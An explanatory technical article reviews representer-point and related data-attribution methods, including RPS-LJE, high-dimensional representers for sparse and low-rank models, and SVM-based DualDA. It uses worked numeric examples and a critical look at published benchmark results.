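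A small gradient does not guarantee an accurate reconstruction, because the derivation drops a term equal to the inverse Hessian times that gradient. Suppose the only training example has feature 1 and a positive label, and the loss is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 5 the gradient is only −0.0067, but the curvature is also about 0.0067, so the Newton step, their ratio, has size about 1. Starting from an anchor very close to 5, the method would reconstruct a weight of about 6. Further training does not remove the error, which stays at about 1 as the weight grows. When a linear layer can separate the classes perfectly, the unpenalized loss has no minimum, and such errors are likely.

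For the ResNet and the LSTM, the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the networks' outputs, but the correlation would be just as high if every score were too large or too small by the same factor.

The derivation also requires a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex in W. Softmax cross-entropy without a penalty is convex but not strictly convex, because adding the same vector to every row of W doesn't change any of the probabilities. Its Hessian therefore has no inverse. Sui and colleagues suggest the standard remedy of damping, adding a small number to each diagonal entry of the Hessian.

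Damping has the same effect on the Hessian as an L2 penalty with 2λ equal to the damping term. In the example with features (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5), a damping term of 10 changes the corrected similarities from 2 and 0 to 0.93 and 0.88, again so close that the coefficients would determine the ranking. A developer who avoids choosing λ may therefore have to choose a damping term instead. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this choice problematic because there may be no correct answer to tune the term against.

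This also limits what the stability tests show. With step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.01, RPS-LJE gave the same top three training images for a CIFAR-10 test image. For one IMDB review, the top three stayed the same with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the first two swapped places at a step size of 1. But the ranking should stabilize as the step shrinks, because W* approaches W†. The damping term is the closer counterpart of λ, and varying it would have been a harder test.

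Even with a suitable Hessian, the third step introduces an error because the true loss is not quadratic between W* and W†. A shorter step reduces this error, but not the error from the gradient being not quite zero at W†.

### The cost of the Hessian

The Hessian of the last layer has a row and a column for every weight in W. With 512 features and ten classes there are 5,120 weights, so the matrix has about 26 million entries and takes up about 105 megabytes. A modern processor can invert it quickly. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes there are about two million weights and 4.2 trillion entries, which would take up 17 terabytes. Ignoring the interactions between classes would reduce this to 17 gigabytes, but would add another approximation.

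Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the usual alternative, which estimates the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector without storing the matrix. This method must repeat the estimate for each test input, and it can diverge if the damping term is too small. They also cite evidence that such estimates are inaccurate when regularization is weak, which is the setting RPS-LJE is meant for. A later algorithm based on the Hessian's largest eigenvalues made influence functions three to four orders of magnitude faster, and RPS-LJE could presumably use it too.

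All three of Sui and colleagues' tasks had two classes. Their experiments therefore do not show how RPS-LJE performs when the Hessian is large.

### Finding wrong labels

For their main quantitative test, Sui and colleagues ran the same kind of search for flipped labels as Yeh and colleagues had, retraining after every 5% of the data. The code that Sui and colleagues released flips 20% of the labels for the ResNet and the LSTM and 30% for XGBoost, which predicted credit risk from the German Credit dataset. The flips lowered test accuracy as follows:

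| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses and cars | 100% | 89% |
| IMDB reviews | 89.8% | 70.9% |
| German Credit | 78.5% | 73.4% |

With 40% of the CIFAR-10 data checked, RPS-LJE had found about 60 more of the roughly 2,000 wrong labels (3%) than the L2 representer had. On IMDB it found about 35 more (1%). These are averages over ten random splits for CIFAR-10 and five for IMDB. On German Credit, RPS-LJE did slightly better than influence functions. Sui and colleagues left out the L2 representer there because they considered its refit incompatible with tree ensembles.

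The gains are small, and the L2 representer may have been at a disadvantage. Sui and colleagues describe refitting the layer to the outputs of the given network, which had learned from the corrupted labels. Fitting the layer to the labels themselves is better for finding corrupted labels, for the reasons given in the section on applying the method, and might have closed the gap of 60 labels out of 4,000 images checked.

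The ranking used each example's value for itself. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains why this finds wrong labels. Giving a mislabelled example more weight greatly lowers its own loss because the model has to change to fit it, while other examples already support a correctly labelled one. In RPS-LJE the equal part does affect this ranking, since it is each example's own logit divided by n. This may be why the results differ slightly from those of influence functions.

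### Judging the explanations

Sui and colleagues also compared the top training examples by eye. On IMDB, they considered RPS-LJE's choices the most coherent because these reviews often opened like the test review, with words such as "This" or "If you". Many film reviews open with "This", so the matches are weak evidence. Influence functions usually picked two of the same three reviews. For the IMDB and German Credit explanations, the researchers removed misclassified training examples for every method because such examples have large gradients. The L2 lists still repeated on IMDB, so misclassified examples were not the only cause of the repetition.

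On German Credit, Sui and colleagues observed that the training examples RPS-LJE selected always had the same checking-account status as the applicant being explained. This holds for the three applicants in the main paper, where all nine examples matched, compared with three of nine for influence functions. But for three more applicants in an appendix, five of nine matched for RPS-LJE and seven of nine for influence functions. With so few cases, the comparison depends on the choice of applicants.

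### Evidence since 2021

Independent tests of RPS-LJE seem scarce. *Influenciae* (Picard, Hervier and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for computing influence values, implements it alongside the L2 representer, influence functions and TracIn, but its documentation includes no results. Later comparisons often use the original method, as *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) does.

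Sui and colleagues did not compare RPS-LJE with TracIn because TracIn needs checkpoints that are rarely available for a deployed model. This is a reasonable objection to the full method, but the 2025 study of limited access computed TracIn from the final checkpoint alone.

The missing comparison matters because TracIn has beaten influence functions in some later tests on wrong labels. *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of MNIST and ranked examples by self-influence. Its method did about as well as TracIn and found 3.83% more mislabelled examples on average than influence functions. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) tested whether methods could suggest the right replacement for a wrong label on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes. On one of the dataset's three sets of labels, TracIn was right 53% of the time and a standard implementation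 of influence functions was right 9% of the time. If RPS-LJE ranks examples almost as last-layer influence functions do, beating those functions does not show that it would beat TracIn.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) found that influence functions were among the best methods for detecting mislabelled data, but that KNN-Shapley did better. KNN-Shapley values a training example by how much its label helps a classifier that copies the labels of the nearest neighbours, and it doesn't use the network's loss or its curvature. RPS-LJE's lead of 1% to 3% on this task is therefore little evidence that it explains individual predictions better.

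## Models with sparse or low-rank parameters

Some models already have an explicit penalty other than L2. A text classifier may have a million features, one for each word or phrase, and only a few thousand training documents. Developers often train such a model with an L1 penalty, which makes most of its weights exactly zero. A recommender system may use a nuclear-norm penalty to fill in a large table of ratings from the few that users have given. Refitting either model with an L2 penalty would produce a different model. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (Tsai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead derives a decomposition for the model as trained, and calls the resulting attributions high-dimensional representers.

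### Why the L2 argument fails

Here, the model has weights θ and gives an input x a single score θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector of x. The L2 argument works because the gradient of λ||θ||² is 2λθ, so dividing it by 2λ gives the weights. The L1 penalty, λ||θ||₁, is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its gradient is λ for a positive weight and −λ for a negative one. Weights of 4 and 0.01 have the same gradient, so the gradient gives a weight's sign but not its size.

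This constant gradient also produces exact zeros. Suppose a single weight w has loss ½(w − 0.5)². With an L2 penalty of 0.5w², the solution is w = 0.25, because the penalty's gradient shrinks as w does. With a penalty of |w|, the gradient stays at 1 for positive w, while the opposing gradient of the loss is at most 0.5 for any w between 0 and 0.5, so the solution is w = 0. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) explains that penalizing the number of nonzero weights directly leads to hard combinatorial problems, and that the L1 norm is the traditional convex substitute.

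The classical representer theorem also fails for the L1 penalty. Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2008), in *When is there a representer theorem?*, showed that such a theorem requires a penalty that never decreases when an orthogonal vector is added to the weights. Among differentiable penalties, only nondecreasing functions of the L2 norm qualify. The L1 norm can decrease. Adding the orthogonal vector (0.5, −1) to (2, 1) gives (2.5, 0), which lowers the norm from 3 to 2.5. The weights of an L1-penalized model therefore need not be a weighted sum of training feature vectors. For example, if the only training example has features (2, 1), the model uses only the first feature, so its weight vector is not a multiple of (2, 1).

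### Subgradients and decomposable penalties

The function |w| has no gradient at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. But any line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1 stays on or below the graph, and each of these slopes is a subgradient of |w| at zero. In general, u is a subgradient of a penalty r at θ if

r(θ′) ≥ r(θ) + u·(θ′ − θ) for every θ′.

At a minimum of the training objective, the gradient of the loss and some subgradient of the penalty sum to zero. In the example with w = 0, the loss has gradient −0.5, and 0.5 is a subgradient of |w|.

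A subgradient of the L1 norm has an entry of 1 for each positive weight, −1 for each negative weight, and any number from −1 to 1 for each zero weight. It therefore has a fixed part on the features that the model uses and a free part on the others. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (Candès and Recht, 2011) calls a norm decomposable at a point if its subgradients split in this way. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (Negahban, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2010) uses a related definition, which requires the penalty on a sum of two vectors to equal the sum of their penalties when one vector lies in a chosen subspace and the other in a suitable subspace orthogonal to it. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4) have norms of 3 and 4 under both L1 and L2. Their sum has an L1 norm of 7 but an L2 norm of 5, so the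 L2 norm does not decompose.

Tsai and colleagues cite this framework for the claim that decomposable penalties give solutions in a low-dimensional subspace. The central result of Negahban and colleagues instead bounds the error between the solution and the true parameter. But the decomposition doesn't require the subspace to be low-dimensional, because it takes its subspace from the trained weights. For an L1 penalty, this subspace consists of the vectors that are zero wherever θ is zero. If no weight is zero, the subspace is the whole space.

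### From a subgradient to the weights

Consider the objective (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ + λr(θ), where the penalty r is a norm. Write Lᵢ′ for the derivative of the loss on example i with respect to its score. At a minimum, some subgradient g of r satisfies (1/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ′φᵢ + λg = 0, so

g = Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ, with αᵢ = −Lᵢ′/(λn).

The coefficients have the same form as before, without the factor of 2 that came from squaring the L2 norm. But the sum now gives a subgradient instead of the weights.

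The remaining step is to find a matrix M that turns every subgradient at θ into θ itself. Tsai and colleagues call this map an inverse transform. Because it is linear, we can apply it to each term of the sum:

θ = Σᵢ αᵢMφᵢ, and therefore θ·φ(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ φᵢ·Mφ(x).

This is again a coefficient times a similarity. If M is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, it has a square root, so the similarity is the inner product of M^½φᵢ and M^½φ(x) and is therefore a kernel.

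With an L2 penalty, the same map (division by 2λ) works for every θ, so the kernel does not depend on the last layer's weights. With an L1 penalty, no fixed map works for every θ, because infinitely many weight vectors have the same signs. M therefore has to contain the sizes of the trained weights, so the similarity between two inputs depends on the model's weights as well as their features.

### Sparse models

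For the L1 norm, Tsai and colleagues choose the map that multiplies each entry by the absolute value of the corresponding weight. Where θⱼ is not zero, the subgradient's entry is the sign of θⱼ, and multiplying it by |θⱼ| gives θⱼ. Where θⱼ is zero, the product is zero whatever the entry was. The similarity is then

Σⱼ |θⱼ| φⱼ(xᵢ) φⱼ(x).

Features with zero weight drop out, and a feature with weight 4 counts four times as much as one with weight 1.

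Suppose a model has three features and two training examples, with feature vectors (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, −2) and targets 4.5 and 6.5. The loss is half the squared error and λ = 0.5, so λn = 1 and each coefficient is the target minus the output. The solution is θ = (4, 1, 0), with outputs of 4 and 6, so both coefficients are 0.5. The sum of the feature vectors weighted by these coefficients is (1, 1, 0), which is a subgradient at θ, as the theorem requires. Multiplying its entries by 4, 1 and 0 gives θ.

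For a new input with features (2, −1, 1), the score is 7. The weighted similarities are 8 for the first example and 8 − 2 = 6 for the second, so their representer values are 4 and 3. With ordinary inner products, the similarities would be 4 and −2, and the values would be 2 and −1, which add up to 1 instead of 7. The second example would also appear inhibitory, only because it differs from the new input in a feature that doesn't affect the score.

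The weighting by |θⱼ| also follows from the L2 theorem. At the trained weights, the L1 penalty λ|θⱼ| has the same gradient as a squared penalty cθⱼ² with c fixed at λ/(2|θⱼ|). The sparse model is therefore also a stationary point of an L2-penalized objective on the features it uses, with a heavier penalty on features with small weights. Rescaling the features to make this penalty uniform gives the similarity above. Bach and colleagues describe training algorithms that use the same idea to solve a sequence of reweighted L2 problems.

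### Other similarities fit the same identity

The theorem does not require the weights |θⱼ|. Candès and Recht note that every subgradient g of a norm at θ satisfies g·θ = ||θ||. The matrix θθᵀ/||θ||₁ therefore also turns every subgradient of the L1 norm into θ, since θ(θ·g)/||θ||₁ = θ. With this matrix, the similarity between a training example and an input is the product of their scores, divided by ||θ||₁.

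The average of two valid maps is also valid, and there are many others. In the example, any symmetric matrix works if its first two rows add up to 4 and 1 and its third row and column are zero. One such matrix has 8 and 5 as its first two diagonal entries and −4 in the two positions between them. It has no negative eigenvalues, so it too defines a kernel. These are the resulting values for the same input:

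| Map | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights \|θⱼ\| | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| θθᵀ/\|\|θ\|\|₁ | 2.8 | 4.2 | 7 |
| Average of these two | 3.4 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Diagonal entries 8 and 5 | 10 | −3 | 7 |

All four rows use the same model and coefficients, and each decomposition is exact, but they differ in which example matters more and even in whether the second is excitatory. This problem is separate from the non-unique coefficients mentioned earlier, which arise even when the kernel is fixed.

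Some conclusions hold for every valid map M. The free part of a subgradient can vary, and M must give the same θ for every version, so M cannot depend on features with zero weight. The coefficients do not depend on M, so ranking examples by coefficient to find wrong labels gives the same result for every map. But M does affect how a particular score is divided among the training examples, including the ranking and signs of their contributions.

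One reason to prefer |θⱼ| is that it is the only valid map that treats each feature separately. Another is that, with θθᵀ/||θ||₁, similarity depends on the new input only through that input's score, so every input with a positive score gets the same ranking of training examples. Both reasons concern what makes a good explanation and do not follow from the optimality condition.

Tsai and colleagues note that the inverse transform may not be unique and suggest averaging the similarities when there are several. That works as a convention when there are two natural candidates, as in the low-rank case below. In general, though, there are infinitely many inverse transforms, and the average depends on which ones we include. Anyone reporting these scores should therefore state which transform they used, just as they should state λ and the targets of the refit when reporting L2 representer values.

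### Low-rank models

In a low-rank model, the parameter is a matrix Θ. Each training example is a matrix Xᵢ of the same shape, and its score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of Θ and Xᵢ. The singular value decomposition of Θ is UΣVᵀ, where U and V each have orthogonal columns of length 1, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of the positive singular values. The rank of Θ is the number of these values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, so penalizing it makes some of them exactly zero, as an L1 penalty does with weights.

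Every subgradient of the nuclear norm at Θ has the form UVᵀ + R, where R can be any matrix with UᵀR = 0, RV = 0 and no singular value above 1. The term UVᵀ is fixed by Θ and contains its singular directions but not its singular values, just as the L1 subgradient contains the signs of the parameters but not their sizes.

There are two natural ways to put the singular values back. Multiplying a subgradient on the left by UΣUᵀ gives UΣVᵀ, because UᵀU is the identity and UᵀR is zero. Multiplying on the right by VΣVᵀ gives the same result. We therefore have two exact decompositions:

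Θ = Σᵢ αᵢ UΣUᵀXᵢ and Θ = Σᵢ αᵢ XᵢVΣVᵀ.

The first compares a training example with a new input in the column space of Θ, and the second compares them in its row space.

Argyriou and colleagues had already discussed a representer theorem for the nuclear norm, in which each column of the matrix is a weighted sum of the training inputs for all the columns. Like the classical theorem, it gives no formula for these weights.

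### Other users and other items

In a recommender system, Θ is a table of predicted ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. A training example is one observed rating, so Xᵢ has a 1 in that user's row and that item's column and zeros everywhere else. Penalizing the nuclear norm of Θ allows a rating in one cell to affect predictions in others. With an L2 penalty on the whole table, the model would predict zero for every missing rating, because the inner product of the Xᵢ matrices for two different cells is zero.

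For a prediction about a user and an item, the column-space decomposition has nonzero terms only for other users' ratings of the same item. Tsai and colleagues call these user-based attributions. Each term is the rating's coefficient times the similarity between the two users. The row-space decomposition gives item-based attributions, whose terms come from the same user's ratings of other items. If the loss is half the squared error, the coefficient is the rating's error (actual minus predicted) divided by λ times the number of ratings.

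Suppose Ana rated two films 4.75 and 2.5, and Ben rated only the first, at 2.5. If λ times the number of ratings is 1, the model predicts 4 and 2 for Ana and 2 and 1 for Ben. The coefficients of the three observed ratings are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. In the user-based decomposition, Ben's predicted rating of 1 for the second film comes entirely from Ana's rating of that film. It is the product of that rating's coefficient, 0.5, and the similarity between the two users, 2. In the item-based decomposition, the same prediction comes entirely from Ben's rating of the first film.

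The matrix version of θθᵀ/||θ||₁ also gives an exact decomposition, in which each rating's share is proportional to its coefficient times its predicted value:

| Decomposition | Ana, first film | Ana, second film | Ben, first film |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item-based | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product of scores | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Tsai and colleagues observe that only ratings with the same user or the same item are relevant to a prediction, which follows from the two maps they use. Under the third map, Ana's rating of the first film has the largest share, although the prediction is for a different user and a different film.

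A rating can also affect a prediction even if its score is zero. If we delete Ana's rating of the first film and keep the penalty equally strong relative to each rating, the remaining data no longer determine Ben's prediction, because any value from −1.5 to 1.5 gives the same minimum of the objective. Ana's two ratings together showed how the films compare, and the user and item similarities contain that information without linking it to any particular rating.

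Tsai and colleagues merge the user-based and item-based attributions into one sorted list. Each set adds up to the whole prediction, so the merged list adds up to twice the prediction when the rating being explained is not in the training data. Halving every score would correct the total without changing the order.

### Factorized and two-tower models

Most recommenders do not use a nuclear norm. A factorized model gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts a rating as the inner product of the two embeddings. A two-tower model computes the embeddings with two neural networks, one for users and one for items. In both models, the embedding length k limits the rank of the table of predictions.

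The theorem doesn't cover these models when they are trained without a penalty. Retraining them with a nuclear norm penalty might change their behaviour, so Tsai and colleagues assume that the original training regularized them implicitly, and apply the same formula. They drop the factor containing λ, which is unknown and does not affect the ranking.

They do not test this assumption, and it can fail completely. When a factorized model without a penalty reaches a stationary point, the gradient with respect to a user's embedding is zero. The embeddings of the items that the user rated, each multiplied by the derivative of its loss, therefore sum to zero. Taking the inner product of this sum with any other item's embedding shows that the item-based scores also sum to zero, whatever the predicted rating. The user-based scores sum to zero for the same reason. The original method failed in the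 same way when an L2 penalty was added afterwards to a network trained without one. A hard limit on rank does not prevent this, since it does not shrink the remaining singular values.

If the developer trained the factorized model with an L2 penalty on both sets of embeddings, no such assumption is necessary. When the gradient for a user's embedding is zero, that embedding equals a weighted sum of item embeddings, which gives the item-based decomposition exactly. This is the original last-layer theorem, with the item embeddings as feature vectors and the user's embedding as the weights. Tsai and colleagues state that the L2 representer cannot handle a final layer that is a product of two matrices, but it can handle one matrix at a time. The argument does not extend directly to two-tower models, because a tower shares its parameters among many users or items, so the gradient for each embedding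 need not be zero at a stationary point.

The formula alone does not give definite scores, because they depend on how the embeddings are scaled. Doubling every user embedding and halving every item embedding leaves all the predictions unchanged but multiplies the user similarities by 4 and divides the item similarities by 4. Tsai and colleagues therefore rescale the embeddings using the singular value decomposition of the full table of predictions. This table has about 575 million cells for the Amazon data in their experiments, so they avoid building it by decomposing the two embedding matrices separately and then decomposing a k × k matrix that combines them.

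### An explanation of a film recommendation

Tsai and colleagues illustrate the method with a factorized model trained on MovieLens-100k, a set of film ratings from 1 to 5. The model predicted that a user with 87 past ratings would give *Star Trek VI* 3.89. These were the six item-based scores of the largest size:

| Film | User's rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Men in Black* | 3 | −4.55 |
| *Diabolique* | 2 | −4.03 |
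| *Independence Day* | 5 | 3.52 |
| *Star Trek IV* | 5 | 3.12 |
| *Star Trek V* | 2 | −2.86 |
| *Star Trek: First Contact* | 5 | 2.59 |

The model had no access to titles or genres, so the presence of three other *Star Trek* films in the list suggests that it had learned a real relation between them. Tsai and colleagues also find it reasonable that ratings of 5 have positive scores and ratings of 2 or 3 have negative ones, but with squared error, the sign of the coefficient depends on whether the user's rating was above or below the model's prediction for that film. A high rating can have a negative score, as in another example where the user's rating of 5 for *Soul Food* scored −8.67 for *Star Wars*.

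In a third example, the model predicted 3.37 for *Top Gun*, and all six top scores were negative and belonged to films the user had rated 1 or 2. The user can see from such a list which ratings lowered the prediction, but not why it was still above 3. Films that the user rated much lower than the model predicted have large coefficients and can dominate the list even if they are only moderately similar, as happened with the L2 representer. Across the three examples, 13 of the 18 listed films share a genre with the recommended film, but this is weak evidence without the figure for randomly chosen films.

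### Deletion tests on sparse classifiers

The main quantitative evidence comes from deletion tests. For L1-penalized logistic regression, Tsai and colleagues trained models on 20 newsgroups (newsgroup posts, with 1,355,191 features and 17,997 training examples), Gisette (handwritten 4s and 9s), and Rcv1 (news articles). All three models were 97.5% accurate. For each of 1,600 test inputs, they removed between 1% and 5% of the training examples, retrained the model, and measured the change in its score. As before, a lower AUC-DEL₊ and a higher AUC-DEL₋ are better.

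| Dataset | Measure | High-dimensional representer | L2 formula | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | AUC-DEL₊ | −3.73 | −2.47 | −2.58 |
| | AUC-DEL₋ | 7.48 | 5.21 | 4.89 |
| | Milliseconds | 61 | 59 | 2,678 |
| Gisette | AUC-DEL₊ | −1.00 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| | AUC-DEL₋ | 3.12 | 2.12 | 0.52 |
| | Milliseconds | 87 | 130 | 3,629 |
| Rcv1 | AUC-DEL₊ | −3.21 | −2.78 | −2.65 |
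| | AUC-DEL₋ | 3.17 | 2.73 | 3.07 |
| | Milliseconds | 11 | 6 | 264 |

Removing random examples changed the scores by about 0.01 or less. The high-dimensional representer did best on every dataset and was 25 to 44 times as fast as influence functions. On Rcv1, though, the 95% confidence intervals of the two methods overlapped for AUC-DEL₋.

These tests are cleaner than the earlier ones on BERT because the training problem is convex, so retraining adds little noise, and because the models were trained with the penalty that the theorem assumes. Tsai and colleagues applied the L2 formula to the sparse model without refitting the model, so that formula and their own used the same coefficients up to a constant factor and differed only in how they measured similarity. Weighting the features by |θⱼ| therefore accounts for the whole improvement, which in AUC-DEL₊ was 51% on 20 newsgroups, 73% on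 Gisette and 15% on Rcv1. The comparison is less informative about the L2 representer as originally proposed, with a refitted layer.

The worse result for influence functions is more surprising, since they are meant to predict the effect of removal. One possible reason is that the groups removed were large. On 20 newsgroups, 5% of the training set is about 900 posts, and adding up individual influences can misjudge the effect of removing that many. The influence formula also keeps the set of features with nonzero weights fixed, whereas a retrained L1 model can drop some features and start using others.

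The tests support using the weights |θⱼ| to find examples whose removal matters. Tsai and colleagues tested no other valid map, so the results do not show that this one is best. A deletion test could compare several maps, since they rank the examples differently for the same model.

### Deletion tests on recommenders

For recommenders, Tsai and colleagues used about a million film ratings from MovieLens-1M and 284,867 ratings of video games from Amazon. They removed 10 to 50 ratings at a time from MovieLens and 3 to 15 from Amazon. They compared their method with fast influence analysis, an approximation of influence functions for factorized models, and with TracIn. The two-tower model was YoutubeNet. Each cell gives AUC-DEL₊ followed by AUC-DEL₋:

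| Model and data | High-dimensional representer | Fast influence analysis | TracIn | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm, MovieLens | −0.225, 0.160 | – | – | −0.002, −0.002 |
| Factorized, MovieLens | −0.196, 0.169 | −0.101, 0.072 | −0.217, 0.161 | −0.002, −0.001 |
| Two-tower, MovieLens | −0.227, 0.214 | −0.096, 0.113 | −0.161, 0.165 | −0.001, 0.006 |
| Factorized, Amazon | −0.184, 0.080 | −0.123, −0.009 | −0.312, 0.158 | −0.070, −0.077 |
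| Two-tower, Amazon | −0.234, 0.294 | −0.056, 0.069 | −0.245, 0.276 | −0.032, −0.032 |

The ratings were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.2 corresponds to 0.4 stars on the original scale. On Amazon, where the average user had only about 18 ratings, even removing ratings at random lowered predictions, so the AUC-DEL₊ figures for that dataset overstate how well each method chose which ratings to remove.

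The high-dimensional representer beat fast influence analysis in every comparison. It was clearly better than TracIn for the two-tower model on MovieLens, but clearly worse for the factorized model on Amazon, where TracIn's scores were nearly twice as large. For the two-tower model on Amazon, the confidence intervals of the representer and TracIn overlapped.

Only the first row tests a model with the nuclear-norm penalty that the theorem requires, and the only baseline there was random removal. That model was also less accurate than the factorized one, with a mean absolute error of 0.54 compared with 0.36. Its training stopped after at most 20 iterations, so it may not have reached the minimum that the theorem assumes. The other four rows test the formula on models to which its derivation does not apply.

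TracIn gives a better justification for using the formula there. In a factorized model, the gradient of a predicted rating with respect to the user's embedding is the item's embedding, and vice versa. Multiplying the gradients for two ratings by the same user therefore gives a derivative of the loss times the similarity of the two items, which is the item-based formula apart from the rescaling. Tsai and colleagues describe TracIn on these models as an ensemble of high-dimensional representers over the checkpoints. Under this interpretation, a score estimates how much a further training step on one rating would change the prediction. The interpretation requires neither a penalty nor a stationary point, but the scores are no longer shares of the predicted rating.

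### Finding false dislikes

Tsai and colleagues also used the scores to clean training data. Many recommenders learn only from what users chose, and treat everything else as a dislike. Some of these supposed dislikes are wrong, because the user never saw the item. For each supposed dislike, the researchers added up its scores for all the known likes in the training data. They then removed those with the most negative totals and retrained the model.

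They tested this on MovieLens-100k by hiding half of the known likes and counting how many were among the removed dislikes. Ranking by loss or by fast influence analysis found slightly more of them than high-dimensional representers did, but removing the dislikes chosen by the representers improved the retrained model's recommendations the most. The reviewers of the 2018 method had noticed a similar gap between finding more errors and improving accuracy. The representer ranking used the similarities as well as the coefficients, so it could favour errors that affected many predictions over those that the model fitted badly.

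## Sparse attributions from a support vector machine, and links to input features

With a softmax layer fitted to labels, almost every training example contributes to every logit, because the layer's probabilities never reach exactly 0 or 1. If there are 50,000 training images, the few a user can look at may account for only a small part of the logit.

In *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues (2025) therefore refit the last layer as a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier whose coefficients are exactly zero for training examples that it classifies correctly and by more than a set margin. The paper extends their earlier work on DualView, and they call the new attribution method DualDA.

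### How the zeros arise

An SVM aims for the logit of the correct class to exceed every other logit by at least 1. Call the gap between the correct logit and its strongest rival the lead. The loss on a training example is 1 minus the lead if the lead is below 1, and zero otherwise. Training minimizes

½||W||² + C Σᵢ Lᵢ,

where the constant C sets the weight of the loss relative to the penalty. Dividing by Cn gives the usual objective with λ = 1/(2Cn). C therefore equals 1/(2λn), which is also the upper limit on the size of a softmax coefficient.

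For most examples, the last-layer theorem gives the coefficients. If the lead is above 1, small changes in the logits do not affect the loss, so every coefficient is zero. If the lead is below 1, the coefficient is C for the example's own label and −C for the highest-scoring other label. The formula fails only when the lead is exactly 1, because the slope of the loss jumps there.

The SVM's dual problem, which has one variable per constraint, covers this case as well. Write ξᵢ for the loss on example i. The constraints are that the correct logit exceeds each rival by at least 1 − ξᵢ and that ξᵢ is not negative. Each constraint has a multiplier μᵢⱼ ≥ 0, and the multiplier for the example's own label belongs to the constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0. Setting the derivative with respect to ξᵢ to zero gives Σⱼ μᵢⱼ = C. Doing the same for row j of W gives

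Wⱼ = Σᵢ αᵢⱼ φ(xᵢ), with αᵢⱼ = Cyᵢⱼ − μᵢⱼ.

The softmax coefficient is C(yᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ), so μᵢⱼ/C takes the place of the probability. These ratios are also non-negative and sum to 1 over the classes, but unlike softmax probabilities, they can be exactly 0 or 1. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. When the lead is above 1, only ξᵢ ≥ 0 does, so the multiplier for the example's own label is C and all the example's coefficients are zero. The examples with nonzero coefficients, called support vectors, have a lead of exactly 1 (on the margin) or less (inside it).

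Other losses can also be modified to produce zeros. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) gives a general way to do this, because algorithms that safely discard training examples need a sparse dual solution.

### The choice of C

A model with a single weight w shows the effect of C. Its three training examples belong to the same class and have features 1, 2 and 4, so their leads are w, 2w and 4w. The penalty is ½w². For a new input with feature 3, the examples have these shares:

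| C | w | First example | Second example | Third example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With a small C, the penalty keeps the weight so low that every lead is below 1, and all three examples have the same coefficient. As C rises, the weight and the leads grow, until only the example with the smallest lead has a nonzero coefficient.

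If C is small enough that every training image lies inside the margin, each image has a coefficient of C for its own label. If the features are also non-negative, the most excitatory examples for "horse" are the horse images with the largest inner products with the input, so DualDA becomes a similarity search within one class.

A large C gives a shorter list by leaving out redundant examples. In the last row, the second example has no share, although it would keep the weight at 0.5 if the first were missing. The coefficients may also be arbitrary. If two identical images lie on the margin, splitting their combined coefficient in any way gives the same W, provided neither part exceeds C. A softmax layer always gives equal coefficients to identical images with the same label.

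An SVM does not always produce sparse attributions, because every training example can become a support vector when the features greatly outnumber the examples. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) analyses this case using the same dual problem.

### Shares and removal effects in an SVM

Yolcu and colleagues connect DualDA with influence functions. Their theorem states that an example's share equals the rate at which the score falls as the example loses weight, provided the example does not lie exactly on the margin. Their proof treats the Hessian as the identity matrix, which means only the penalty contributes curvature. This requires the stronger condition that no training example lies exactly on the margin.

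The middle row of the table is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The first example has a lead of 0.5, so it lies inside the margin, and its share is 0.9. But removing it leaves the score at 1.5, because the coefficient of the second example, which is on the margin, rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and keeps the weight at 0.5.

In the top row, no example lies on the margin, and each share gives the exact effect of removing its example. For instance, deleting the third example lowers the score by 0.36. But when C is large and the SVM separates the classes, every support vector lies on the margin, so the theorem's condition excludes every example that has a share.

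### Does the SVM behave like the network?

Research on gradient descent gives a theoretical reason to use an SVM. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights, and their direction approaches the maximum-margin solution. For weights of a given size, this solution maximizes the smallest lead that the correct class's score has over any other class's score on the training examples. An SVM with a large enough C finds the same direction, and a softmax layer fitted to the labels approaches it as λ goes to zero.

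The exponentials in the softmax explain this limit. Suppose the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−lead)), replaces the SVM's loss for the three training examples above. At a penalty that gives w = 1, the examples supply 46%, 41% and 12% of every score. At a weaker penalty that gives w = 5, the first supplies 98.7% and the second 1.3%. The L2 representer itself therefore becomes nearly sparse when λ is small and the classes are separable. This applies only to a layer fitted to labels. As λ shrinks, a layer fitted to the given network's probabilities instead approaches one that reproduces those probabilities.

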